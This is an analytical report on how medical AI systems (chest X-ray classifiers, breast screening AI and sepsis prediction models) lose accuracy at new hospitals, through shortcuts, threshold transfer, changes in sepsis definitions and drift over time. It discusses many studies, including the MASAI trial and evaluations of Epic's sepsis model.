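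A network that the researchers trained to recognize which hospital an X-ray came from was correct for 99.95% of the NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai's and 95.6% of Indiana's. It relied partly on the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. Covering the token would not have helped much, because nearly three quarters of the regions in a typical NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with near certainty. Within Mount Sinai, a network separated portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). A model trained only on one hospital's patients can therefore still learn to use the department as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia.

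These findings don't prove that the pneumonia model used signs of which hospital a scan came from, so Zech and colleagues tested this directly. They built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH. Pneumonia was always present in 5% of the total, and they varied only how the cases were split between the hospitals. A stronger link between hospital and disease raised the model's score on new patients from those two hospitals but not on patients in Indiana. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the scores were 0.739 and 0.732. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, they were 0.899 and 0.641.

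The model trained on both hospitals' natural data had the highest score of the three in Indiana, though the confidence intervals overlap, so these results don't show that pooling data from several hospitals is a mistake. But the model's score at the hospitals it was trained on was a poor guide to its score elsewhere. Some of the fall may also have come from the labels, since the software that labelled Mount Sinai's X-rays counted pneumonia as present when a radiologist had only raised it as a possibility.

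### COVID-19 and the marker in the corner

Two years later, during the pandemic, developers in a hurry took X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one collection and X-rays of everyone else from another. A system could therefore tell the two groups apart by differences between the collections instead of signs of disease. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a system in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Their positive images were 408 X-rays that others had gathered from scientific articles and websites, and their negative images were the NIH images that Zech and colleagues had also used. The system did very well on held-back images from these collections but lost half of its predictive performance on images from the Valencia region of Spain.

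The researchers then altered individual images to see what the system responded to. When they copied the left-right marker from a COVID-19 patient's X-ray onto a healthy person's, the system's estimated odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the picture, where they tended to be in the positive images, raised the odds about 700-fold. These figures come from single examples, but both changes were far larger than those produced by random patches of the same size.

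DeGrave and colleagues also tested less troubling explanations for the drop in performance. Simpler networks lost as much, which counts against the idea that the original was too complex. The Spanish images might have been harder to classify, because patients with a positive laboratory test counted as positive even if their lungs looked normal. But the gap persisted when the researchers counted only patients whose X-rays showed signs of the disease according to a radiologist. A gap also appeared when they trained on the Spanish images and tested on the original ones, even though the Spanish positive and negative images came from the same region.

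They also found that a model can do well in external validation while relying on a shortcut. A network can recognise a patient's sex, or whether the X-ray beam entered from the front or the back, equally well in any hospital. If either is linked with COVID-19 in both places, a model that relies on it can still score well on the external test. Zech and colleagues describe a similar problem caused by treatment. Doctors treat pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, by inserting a drain, so a model may learn to find the drain. It would score well in any hospital that tests it on treated patients, but miss new arrivals in the emergency department, who have no drain yet.

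When a shortcut stops working, only the AI's accuracy should fall, because radiologists do not diagnose pneumonia from a token in the corner of the image. The AI's advantage over radiologists would then shrink by the same amount. However, neither study tested radiologists on the same images, so neither measured an advantage or its loss.

### Newer image models

Both studies used DenseNet-121, a standard network design at the time. Many recent systems start instead from a foundation model, which is trained on a very large and varied collection of images and then adapted to particular tasks. That variety should make the quirks of any one hospital's images less useful for making predictions.

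These models still pick up the quirks. A foundation model turns each image into a list of numbers, and researchers can test whether a simple classifier can identify the hospital or scanner from that list. In *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026), such a classifier picked the right scanner manufacturer out of 15 for 85.7% of chest X-rays, and the right institution out of 37 for 46.6%. The hospital is easier to identify from microscope images of tissue. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong and colleagues (2025) tested ten models, and in all but one the medical centre could be predicted with 93% to 99% accuracy, according to the summary in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025). Mislabelled tissue also tended to get its wrong label because it resembled other tissue from the same hospital.

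That last result is evidence of harm, but *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out that high recognition rates alone are not, because a model can encode the hospital without relying on it. Two other studies support this distinction. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) found that the scanning site could be identified from brain scans even with untrained networks, so the site information comes largely from the images themselves. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) found that the scanner could be identified almost perfectly from all 11 blood-cell models studied, but how well it could be identified had almost no relation to how much accuracy the models lost on other datasets.

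A better test of reliance compares images with and without the suspected shortcut. In a study by Luke Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, the older kind of network had an AUROC of 0.940 for pneumothorax on NIH X-rays with a drain and 0.770 on those without. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, using MedCLIP, a model trained on X-rays and written reports. It scored 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. This much smaller gap would suggest less reliance on drains if the labels were reliable, but when Pedersen and colleagues inspected five of the images by eye, three labelled as having no drain had one. They also cite an earlier test in which six models of this family all did better when a drain was visible.

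The most useful recent evidence on accuracy at a new hospital comes from Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* They trained two networks on the NIH X-rays, a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer (a newer design), neither of which is a foundation model, and tested them at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Averaged over the findings the sites had in common, the AUROC fell slightly at Stanford, from 0.857 to 0.824 for the DenseNet and from 0.844 to 0.803 for the transformer. In Hanoi it rose from 0.829 to 0.893 for the DenseNet and from 0.817 to 0.886 for the transformer, probably because panels of five radiologists had labelled the Hanoi images, while software had extracted the NIH labels from written reports.

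The decision thresholds transferred far worse. Chapagai and colleagues had set them on NIH data, and at Stanford the DenseNet's sensitivity for oedema (fluid in the lungs) fell from 42.4% to 0.8%, meaning it detected one in 121 patients with the condition. The model still ranked patients well, with an AUROC above 0.82, but the scores of those it missed had dropped below the threshold. Sensitivity rose for some other findings, so the thresholds were too high for some findings and too low for others.

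Displaying a heatmap of the regions that influenced a model's answer may not help radiologists notice when the model is wrong. Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly each heatmap concentrated on the chest and used this, together with the model's confidence, to predict which findings were wrong. Including the heatmap measure barely improved the predictions at any hospital. With the DenseNet, it made them worse in Hanoi, because findings there were more likely to be wrong when the heatmap concentrated more strongly on the chest.

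### Breast screening: from Britain to America

Breast screening is the best field for studying these problems because researchers have compared AI with radiologists on the same images, used it in different countries, observed changes in the machines, and finally run a randomised trial.

*International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* (McKinney, Sieniek and colleagues, 2020) drew the most attention of these comparisons. It tested Google's system against the decisions radiologists had originally made on the same mammograms, which came from 25,856 women at two sites in London and 3,097 at one American academic hospital. The AI missed fewer cancers than the radiologists, by 2.7 percentage points in Britain and 9.4 in America. It also raised fewer false alarms, by 1.2 points in Britain and 5.7 in America.

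The researchers then trained a version only on scans from British women and tested it on scans from American women, and it still beat the radiologists. This is evidence that an AI's lead can carry over to a country that screens differently. In the US, one radiologist reads each mammogram and women return every year or two, while in the UK, two radiologists read it and women return every three years.

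The original system's larger lead in America is harder to explain. The American radiologists may have been less accurate than the British ones. But the American set was also enriched, which causes the problems described in the previous section. It included every woman who had had a biopsy at the hospital over 17 years, and 686 of the 3,097 women in the set had cancer. The developers ran the transfer test themselves, on past images from a single American hospital.

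### A software upgrade in Scotland

In a later study, *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023) ran a commercial system called Mia on 55,916 ordinary examinations, without enrichment, from the breast screening programme in Grampian, north-east Scotland. Mia gives each examination a score between 0 and 1, and its manufacturer, Kheiron, had set 0.1117 as the threshold for recalling a woman for more tests. At that threshold Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, compared with the 5.0% the screening service recalled.

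Mia ranked the women well, with an AUROC of 0.95, but its threshold did not transfer. The same had happened with the oedema patients at Stanford. Kheiron had trained Mia on images from several makes of machine, including an older Hologic model. Grampian's machines were also made by Hologic, but nobody had tested Mia on the model Grampian used.

The manufacturer calculated a new threshold from 16,204 Grampian examinations, some of which were not among the 55,916, and this revealed a second problem. On four of the five machines, the share of women that Mia would recall jumped when the machine's own software was upgraded from version 1.7 to 1.8. Mia's monthly recall rate was between 8.3% and 13.2% before the upgrades and between 23.8% and 38.6% afterwards, though Mia itself had not changed. The upgrades happened on a different date for each machine, so a sudden change in the women or their cancers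 is unlikely to explain the jumps.

The radiologists' accuracy hardly changed. The first radiologist to read each image had a sensitivity of 85.4% before the upgrades and 87.9% after them, and a specificity of 95.1% before and 95.6% after. De Vries and colleagues left out the second radiologist's readings because that radiologist could see the first one's opinion. This is a clear case in medical imaging of an AI's advantage over humans changing because the AI's accuracy changed while the humans' stayed nearly the same.

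Kheiron then set one threshold for each software version, 0.2712 for the old and 0.4319 for the new. The results below are for the 45,444 of the original 55,916 examinations that were not used in the first recalculation.

| Reader | Sensitivity | Specificity | Women recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, original threshold | 98.3% | 52.1% | 48.3% |
| AI, new thresholds | 91.4% | 87.6% | 13.0% |
| First radiologist | 86.1% | 95.2% | 5.4% |

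Resetting the threshold fixed most of the problem without any retraining, but it did not make Mia better than the radiologist. Mia flagged 16 more of the cancers that screening had found, a difference that could be chance, and would have recalled 3,450 more women. It would also have recalled 47 of the 138 women whose cancers appeared only between screenings. Recalling 13% of women at random would have included about 18 of them, so Mia did better than chance, though a recall does not guarantee that doctors would have found the cancer. British standards call for a recall rate below 9%. De Vries and colleagues conclude that Mia would work best alongside human readers, as Kheiron also recommends.

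This was one product in one region, and another system might have handled the upgrade. Still, routine maintenance invalidated a threshold that had just been calculated from local data. A hospital that tests an AI only at purchase would have missed the problem.

### Poorer images

The manufacturer presumably meant the Scottish upgrade to improve the images. Sarah Verboom of Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands and her colleagues instead made images worse on purpose. AuntMinnieEurope's *Mammographic image quality impacts performance of AI more than radiologists* (2025) describes the experiment, which she presented at a radiology congress in Vienna. Her team took 80 mammograms, half showing cancer, and simulated faults such as blur, noise and wrong contrast. One set of altered images had the lowest quality radiologists would accept, and another was realistic but unacceptable.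 Two commercial AI systems and 13 breast radiologists from five countries read them all. The table shows their AUROCs and, in the last two columns, the AI's lead over the radiologists.

| Image quality | Radiologists | System A | System B | A's lead | B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.95 | −0.04 | +0.19 |
| Acceptable | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.91 | −0.08 | +0.15 |
| Unacceptable | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.87 | −0.15 | +0.11 |

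Both systems got worse as image quality fell and the radiologists did not, so the headline is correct. But System B on unacceptable images still outperformed the radiologists on perfect ones. The difference between the two products is larger than the effect of image quality on either, so someone who had read about only one of them would get the wrong idea of "AI". The exact figures are uncertain because the test used only 80 images. The radiologists' 0.76 also comes from a test in which half of the images showed cancer, whereas radiologists normally see a handful of cancers in a thousand.

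The way an image is taken can also affect radiologists' accuracy. AuntMinnie's *Mammography acquisition parameters affect both AI, radiologist reads* describes a study of 28,278 American screening mammograms by William Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute and colleagues. Higher X-ray exposure was associated with lower specificity for an AI model, by 4.5 percentage points for each standard deviation, but made no detectable difference to radiologists. Stronger breast compression was associated with lower specificity for radiologists, by 1.3 points, but made no detectable difference to the AI. The AI's advantage can therefore grow or shrink when a clinic changes how it takes images, although the larger effect in this study was on the AI.

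### The Swedish trial

All of these studies applied AI to images retrospectively. In MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden, AI was part of the screening itself. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, *Lancet*, 2026) reports the trial's final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is usual in Europe. In the other group, an AI system first gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist then read each low-risk mammogram and two read each high-risk one, and the AI marked suspicious areas for them.

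The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which appear between screenings.

| | With AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 (82 cancers) | 1.76 (93) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval-cancer rate with AI support was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers designed the trial to show that AI support was not appreciably worse, which they had defined in advance as a rate no more than 20% higher. The trial met that standard because the upper limit, 1.18, is below 1.20. It did not show that AI support prevents interval cancers, because the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) nevertheless states that AI support "reduces" later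 diagnoses by 12%. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive subtypes (43 against 59), but Gommers and colleagues report these counts only descriptively.

The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant and held across ages and breast densities. Radiologists with AI support found 338 cancers at screening, compared with 262 in the control group, while interval cancers differed by only 11. Random assignment should have given the groups about the same number of cancers to find, so apart from chance, most of the 76 extra ones must be cancers that would otherwise have been found at a later screening or never. Screening is meant to find cancers earlier, but finding those that would never have come to light leads to needless treatment. Encouragingly, sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for those still confined to the milk ducts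 or lobules, which are more often harmless. Later screening rounds should show more clearly how much of the increase is earlier detection.

This trial is much stronger evidence that AI can improve screening than anything before it. Randomisation rules out the enriched test sets and mismatched patients that weaken the earlier comparisons, the images were whatever four working clinics produced, and the radiologists knew that real women depended on their decisions. The trial also tested transfer, since the developers had trained and tested the system on more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

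The trial, however, compared two ways of organising radiologists' work. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, and the AI never decided on its own whom to recall. The trial did not show an AI advantage in this report's sense, because nobody measured the AI's accuracy alone. The results also cannot show how much of the gain came from the marks on the images and how much from giving a second radiologist to the women who most needed one. Jessie Gommers, the first author, told the *Lancet*'s press office that the study "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI".

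The arrangement probably also protects against the kind of failure that occurred in Scotland. If a software upgrade inflated the risk scores in a clinic organised like those in MASAI, two radiologists would read more of the mammograms. This would take more time, but radiologists would still decide whom to recall, so women would not face many more false alarms. An upgrade that lowered the scores would be more dangerous, because only one radiologist would read high-risk mammograms, and staff would not see a jump in recalls to alert them to the problem.

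Whether MASAI's results hold in another country depends on how similar its screening programme is to Sweden's. Gommers and colleagues list as limitations that the trial covered one country, one type of mammography machine, one AI system, and radiologists with moderate to long experience. Swedish women are screened every 18 months to two years, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. In Britain, screenings are three years apart, so interval cancers have longer to appear, and the comparison between the two groups might come out differently. In American clinics, one radiologist reads each mammogram, so there is no second reading for AI to replace. Adding AI might help more there, because the comparison is with one reader instead of two, but MASAI did not test this.

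Many Swedish regions already use AI support, and Kristina Lång, who led the trial, expects other countries to follow. She told Lund University that the bar for starting is "rather low", since it mostly involves connecting the software to existing computer systems. The Grampian machines were also connected, so a working connection does not show that the AI will be accurate. Lång has also called for continuous monitoring of how AI performs in different programmes and over time. A clinic that copied the Swedish arrangement without this monitoring would be doing something the trial did not test.

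## Sepsis alerts that depend on what clinicians have already done

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Sepsis contributes to about a third of hospital deaths in the United States, and early treatment saves lives, but the first signs are vague. Many hospitals therefore run software that calculates each patient's risk from the electronic record every 15 or 20 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Along with temperatures and blood pressures, the record contains the tests and drugs that clinicians have already ordered. A model that uses those orders can look accurate by detecting that a doctor already suspects sepsis.

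### How an order becomes a prediction

Doctors who suspect sepsis typically order a blood culture (a test for microbes in the blood), a measurement of lactate (which rises when organs are failing) and antibiotics. Suppose they order a culture for 70% of the patients who turn out to have sepsis and for 10% of the others. An order multiplies the odds of sepsis by 7. A rule that flags every patient with a culture order has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90%, so its AUROC is their average, 0.80. But the rule is useless as a warning, because until a doctor orders a culture it gives every patient the same score, which means an AUROC of 0.5.

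The rule's accuracy also depends on how readily local doctors order cultures. At a hospital where they order them more freely, for 70% of patients with sepsis and 30% of the others, an order multiplies the odds of sepsis by only 2.3, and the AUROC falls to 0.70. This is a concept shift, since the same input now implies a different risk, and it can happen even when the two hospitals' patients are alike.

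Unlike the metal token on an X-ray, a clinician's order is a real sign that a patient may be ill, and often a good one. But the order reflects the clinician's judgement, so comparing the model with clinicians counts some of their accuracy as the model's.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems' medical record software serves 54% of American patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024). The first version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2018, is a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted inputs, including antibiotics. Epic built it from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

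Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues published a test on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan and found 0.63. The model issued alerts for 6,971 hospitalisations, including 843 of the 2,552 with sepsis. In 183 of those 843 cases, the patient had not received antibiotics by three hours after the onset of sepsis. These are the cases where an alert could most plausibly have made a difference, and they made up one in every 38 hospitalisations with an alert.

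Other hospitals got similar results. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* reports an average AUROC of 0.65 in outside tests. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a median warning time of zero minutes in two county emergency departments in Houston.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, directly tested whether the model's scores depended on what clinicians had already done. Using 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, 4.9% of them with sepsis, they recalculated the AUROC repeatedly, each time excluding all scores after a certain moment.

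| Scores counted | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Whole stay, up to discharge | 0.87 |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Before an order for intravenous fluids | 0.61 |
| Before the first treatment order (antibiotics or fluids) | 0.55 |
| Before an order for a blood culture | 0.53 |
| Before the first test order (lactate or blood culture) | 0.49 |
| Before any of these orders | 0.47 |

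The 0.87 includes scores from after the patient had developed sepsis, when a warning is too late to help. The 0.62 leaves those out but still includes scores from after clinicians had begun to respond. In 85% of the hospitalisations with sepsis, they had ordered at least one of these tests or treatments before the patient met the formal criteria. When Kamran and colleagues removed the scores that followed an order, the model caught one in five cases, and 5% of its alerts were correct. Since 4.9% of all the hospitalisations involved sepsis, picking patients at random would have done about as well.

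The Epic model's AUROC also fell because an earlier cutoff leaves less information of every kind, not just fewer orders. To estimate this effect, the researchers built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without any orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 when the cutoff moved from before the criteria were met to before any order, a loss of 0.09 compared with 0.15 for the Epic model. This roughly suggests that more than half of the Epic model's loss would have happened to any model, and that the rest came from its dependence on clinicians' actions.

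The scoring method may also have made the result look slightly worse. Kamran and colleagues used each patient's highest score before the cutoff. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours, while patients without it typically stayed for three and a half days, so many of them had far more opportunities to get a high score by chance. This could explain why the AUROC was below 0.5. Even so, the model gave clinicians essentially no useful information at that stage.

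### Who counts as having sepsis

Epic and the 2021 Michigan study reached different results partly because they were predicting different things. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh explains that Epic counted patients as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Billing practices vary between hospitals and even between departments. A model trained this way learns to predict what Singh calls "sepsis that was recognized by clinicians", at the time they recognised it.

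The Michigan researchers instead defined sepsis by the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or by a diagnostic code together with signs of inflammation and organ failure. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition less meaningful to hospitals and patients. Epic objected that the study had ignored the tuning hospitals are supposed to do (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). If tuning meant choosing a better threshold, it could have changed the number of alerts but not the AUROC.

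A test of the model's second version provides the cleanest measurement of how much the definition of sepsis matters. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the model at the Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts without showing clinicians the scores. They then evaluated it on the same 198,494 encounters using three definitions.

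| Definition | Main use | Cases | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | CDC surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

A vendor could therefore raise its model's AUROC by 0.09 by changing only the definition of sepsis. Which definition gives the best result depends on the metric. Alerts were more often correct under Sepsis-3 than under the other two definitions, partly because Sepsis-3 counts more patients as having sepsis.

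When these studies apply Sepsis-3 to records, they count a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. If clinicians miss a case, the patient is labeled as not having sepsis, and a model's correct alert counts as a false alarm. A model can therefore get credit for detecting sepsis earlier than clinicians, but not for finding patients they overlooked, which seriously limits any attempt to measure an AI advantage.

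A sepsis model can warn hours before a patient meets the definition of sepsis and still be later than a doctor. Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025), in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, gave 153 clinicians descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, the clinicians recommended starting antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. At Mass General Brigham, the model's median warning came 3.4 hours before that point. The clinicians were reading about patients who did have sepsis, however, and may have been quicker to suspect it than they would be on a busy ward.

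### The second version

Epic released the new version of its sepsis model in 2022. The model combines many small decision trees, and each health system can tune it on its own past patients. Epic trained it to predict sepsis using the Sepsis-3 definition instead of billing codes. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the model on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had tuned it. The Michigan and Oregon data each came from one large academic hospital, Emory's from six academic and community hospitals in Georgia, and MetroHealth's from a public-service hospital in Cleveland that treats many poorer patients. The researchers counted only scores from before the onset of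 sepsis. They then repeated the analysis with an earlier cutoff, the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC before onset | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before the first order | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
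| Specificity at that threshold | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

In the second row, moving the cutoff to the first order lowered the new model's score by 0.01 to 0.03, compared with 0.15 for the old model in the study by Kamran and colleagues. This is good evidence that the new version detects signs of sepsis in the patients themselves, and that dependence on clinicians' suspicion is a design flaw that developers can largely remove.

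Dutta and colleagues' results support the same conclusion, with one exception. Removing the scores that followed an order for cultures or intravenous antibiotics made little or no difference. But when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Their discussion reports no significant loss before clinical recognition, which is hard to reconcile with that drop. The same restriction raised a measure of how often alerts were correct, so the remaining patients may have been a different, sicker group. In that case, the drop would be weak evidence about the model's inputs.

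The new model still depends on what clinicians have already done. Epic advises against using its scores in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. The model had no reliable score for them, although they were ill almost from the moment they arrived.

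#### Redesign, tuning or easier patients?

The new model's AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 is not directly comparable with the earlier 0.63, because the patients were different. The earlier Michigan studies covered people staying in hospital, while the new one included everyone seen in the emergency department. Many of those patients went home within hours and were easy to tell apart from someone with sepsis. At Mass General Brigham, the new model's AUROC was 0.89 for all encounters but 0.75 for patients admitted from the emergency department.

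Wong and colleagues also ran the old model on the same patients. Its AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.84, and the new model beat it at every site. The improvement is therefore real, though smaller than the headline figures suggest. The old model's AUROC at its best site was slightly higher than the new model's at its worst.

All four systems had tuned the new model locally, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from tuning. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the untuned version on 31,951 hospital visits in the Boston area. Its AUROC was 0.86, in the middle of the range for the tuned versions, which suggests that most of the improvement came from the redesign. A firmer answer would require running both versions on the same patients.

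The same Boston study shows how much the AUROC depends on what counts as one prediction. The AUROC of 0.86 was based on one score per patient, the highest in the eight hours before onset for those with sepsis and the highest of the whole visit for everyone else. Clinicians don't know in advance which eight hours will precede onset. When Tuttle and colleagues tested at each hour whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the average AUROC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. The average AUROC was 0.53 when each alert silenced further alerts for eight hours, which hospitals often arrange to spare staff repeated alerts.

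Wong and colleagues also evaluated each score separately and got 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within twelve hours. The gap may reflect both tuning and the Boston study's comparison of patients at the same hour of their stay. Most sepsis in Boston began soon after arrival, when scores also tended to be high, so pooling all hours raises a model's measured accuracy because it gives higher scores to patients who have just arrived.

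### Why one national threshold would fail

If a regulator or Epic set a single national threshold of 35, MetroHealth would catch 60% of its sepsis cases. Michigan, which needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60%, would catch fewer, possibly far fewer. A national threshold of 14 would let Michigan catch 60%, but it would give the other three systems more false alarms than necessary to catch the same share of their cases.

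Each health system adjusts the model to its own records, and patients differ between systems, so a score of 30 may not mean the same risk in Oregon as in Georgia. A single threshold can be wrong even within one organisation. At Mass General Brigham, the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity was 9 for all encounters and 18 for patients admitted from the emergency department.

Even if every hospital chose a threshold with 60% sensitivity, the share of flagged patients who had sepsis would differ. Of the four hospitals, MetroHealth was where the model had the highest AUROC and specificity, but only 20% of the patients flagged there had sepsis, because sepsis was rare. In Oregon the model ranked patients less well, but 26% of those flagged had sepsis, because it was more than three times as common as at MetroHealth.

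The model did worse at the two academic centres, which had sicker patients and more sepsis that began after admission. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals in which the old version also did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. Many very sick patients without sepsis have the same abnormal readings as those with it. Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

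Length of stay probably contributes too. A typical patient received 93 scores at Michigan and 11 at MetroHealth, so a Michigan patient without sepsis had many more chances to cross the threshold. But length of stay can't be the whole explanation, because Michigan also had the lowest AUROC when the researchers judged each score separately.

### Sepsis Watch in Ohio

Duke University's Sepsis Watch is a neural network trained on patients at its main hospital in North Carolina in 2014 and 2015. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 205,005 visits to four community emergency departments in Ohio during 2020 and 2021. Its AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.960, even though two of the departments weren't attached to a hospital and the test period included the start of the Covid-19 pandemic.

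It is hard to say whether that is better or worse than at Duke, because an earlier version of the paper, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, gives Duke figures of 0.882 and 0.943 in one passage and 0.83 in another. But a model trained at one academic hospital kept working well at four quite different places, more than four years later and without local tuning, so not every sepsis model needs such tuning.

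Duke's model, Sepsis Watch, may be better than the first version of Epic's, but the tests were not equally hard. The Ohio study used only the first 36 hours of visits that began in an emergency department, the setting where Epic's second version also does best. Its definition of sepsis required signs of inflammation, organ damage and an order for a blood culture. This is closer to SEP-1 than to Sepsis-3, and the choice between those two made a difference of 0.05 at Mass General Brigham. When both models detected 60% of cases, their positive predictive values were similar, at 16% to 24% for Sepsis Watch and 13% to 26% for Epic's second version.

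*Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, the Duke team's 2020 account of putting Sepsis Watch into use, listed two gaps: the evidence came from a single centre, and nobody had shown that the model worked outside the emergency department. The Ohio study, most of whose authors are also at Duke, does much to close the first gap. It does not close the second, which includes wards and intensive care, where Epic's model has performed worst.

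The study also did not repeat the test that the first Epic model failed. The inputs to Sepsis Watch include the drugs that staff have already given, and the Ohio researchers counted its scores up to the onset of sepsis, whether or not a clinician had already acted. At the threshold that caught 60% of cases, they report an average warning of about four hours before patients met the definition of sepsis. It is unknown how many of those patients' doctors had already ordered a culture or antibiotics by the time of the warning.

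## How a fixed model loses accuracy over time

A model can lose accuracy even at the hospital that installed it. Its formula and thresholds stay the same until someone updates them, while treatments, record-keeping and patients keep changing. Duke's sepsis model still worked well more than four years after its training data ended, and in another state. Other models have done worse even in their own hospitals, often in ways that the AUROC doesn't measure.

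### What changes around the model

One reason a fixed model loses accuracy is that treatment improves. EuroSCORE estimates a patient's risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes how its accuracy changed over 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland. In 2001, the average predicted risk was 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. In 2011, the average predicted risk was 7.6%, and 2.8% died, so the overestimate had grown from a factor of 1.4 to a factor of 2.7. Predicted risk rose because patients were older and more of them had had a recent heart attack. Yet a smaller share died, presumably because surgery, anaesthesia and aftercare had improved. EuroSCORE's AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 over the period, with no steady decline.

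New coding rules can make a model less accurate even if the patients don't change. In 2015, American hospitals moved from ICD-9, which has about 13,000 codes for diagnoses and procedures, to ICD-10, which has about 68,000. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2025) examined the effect in MIMIC-IV, a public database from Beth Israel Deaconess, the hospital in the Boston emergency-room study. The researchers used 239,246 admissions between 2008 and 2019, trained a separate model on each year to predict death in hospital, and tested every model on every year.

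The models did best on years with the same coding system as their training data, even though Fernández-Narro and colleagues had merged the codes into broad groups to reduce the effect of the change in coding. The share of patients who died stayed about the same. Models trained after the change also did worse on the years before it, which suggests an abrupt change in the records rather than gradual ageing of the models. The database disguises admission dates, so the assigned years can be off by one, but the conclusions held when the researchers used three-year blocks.

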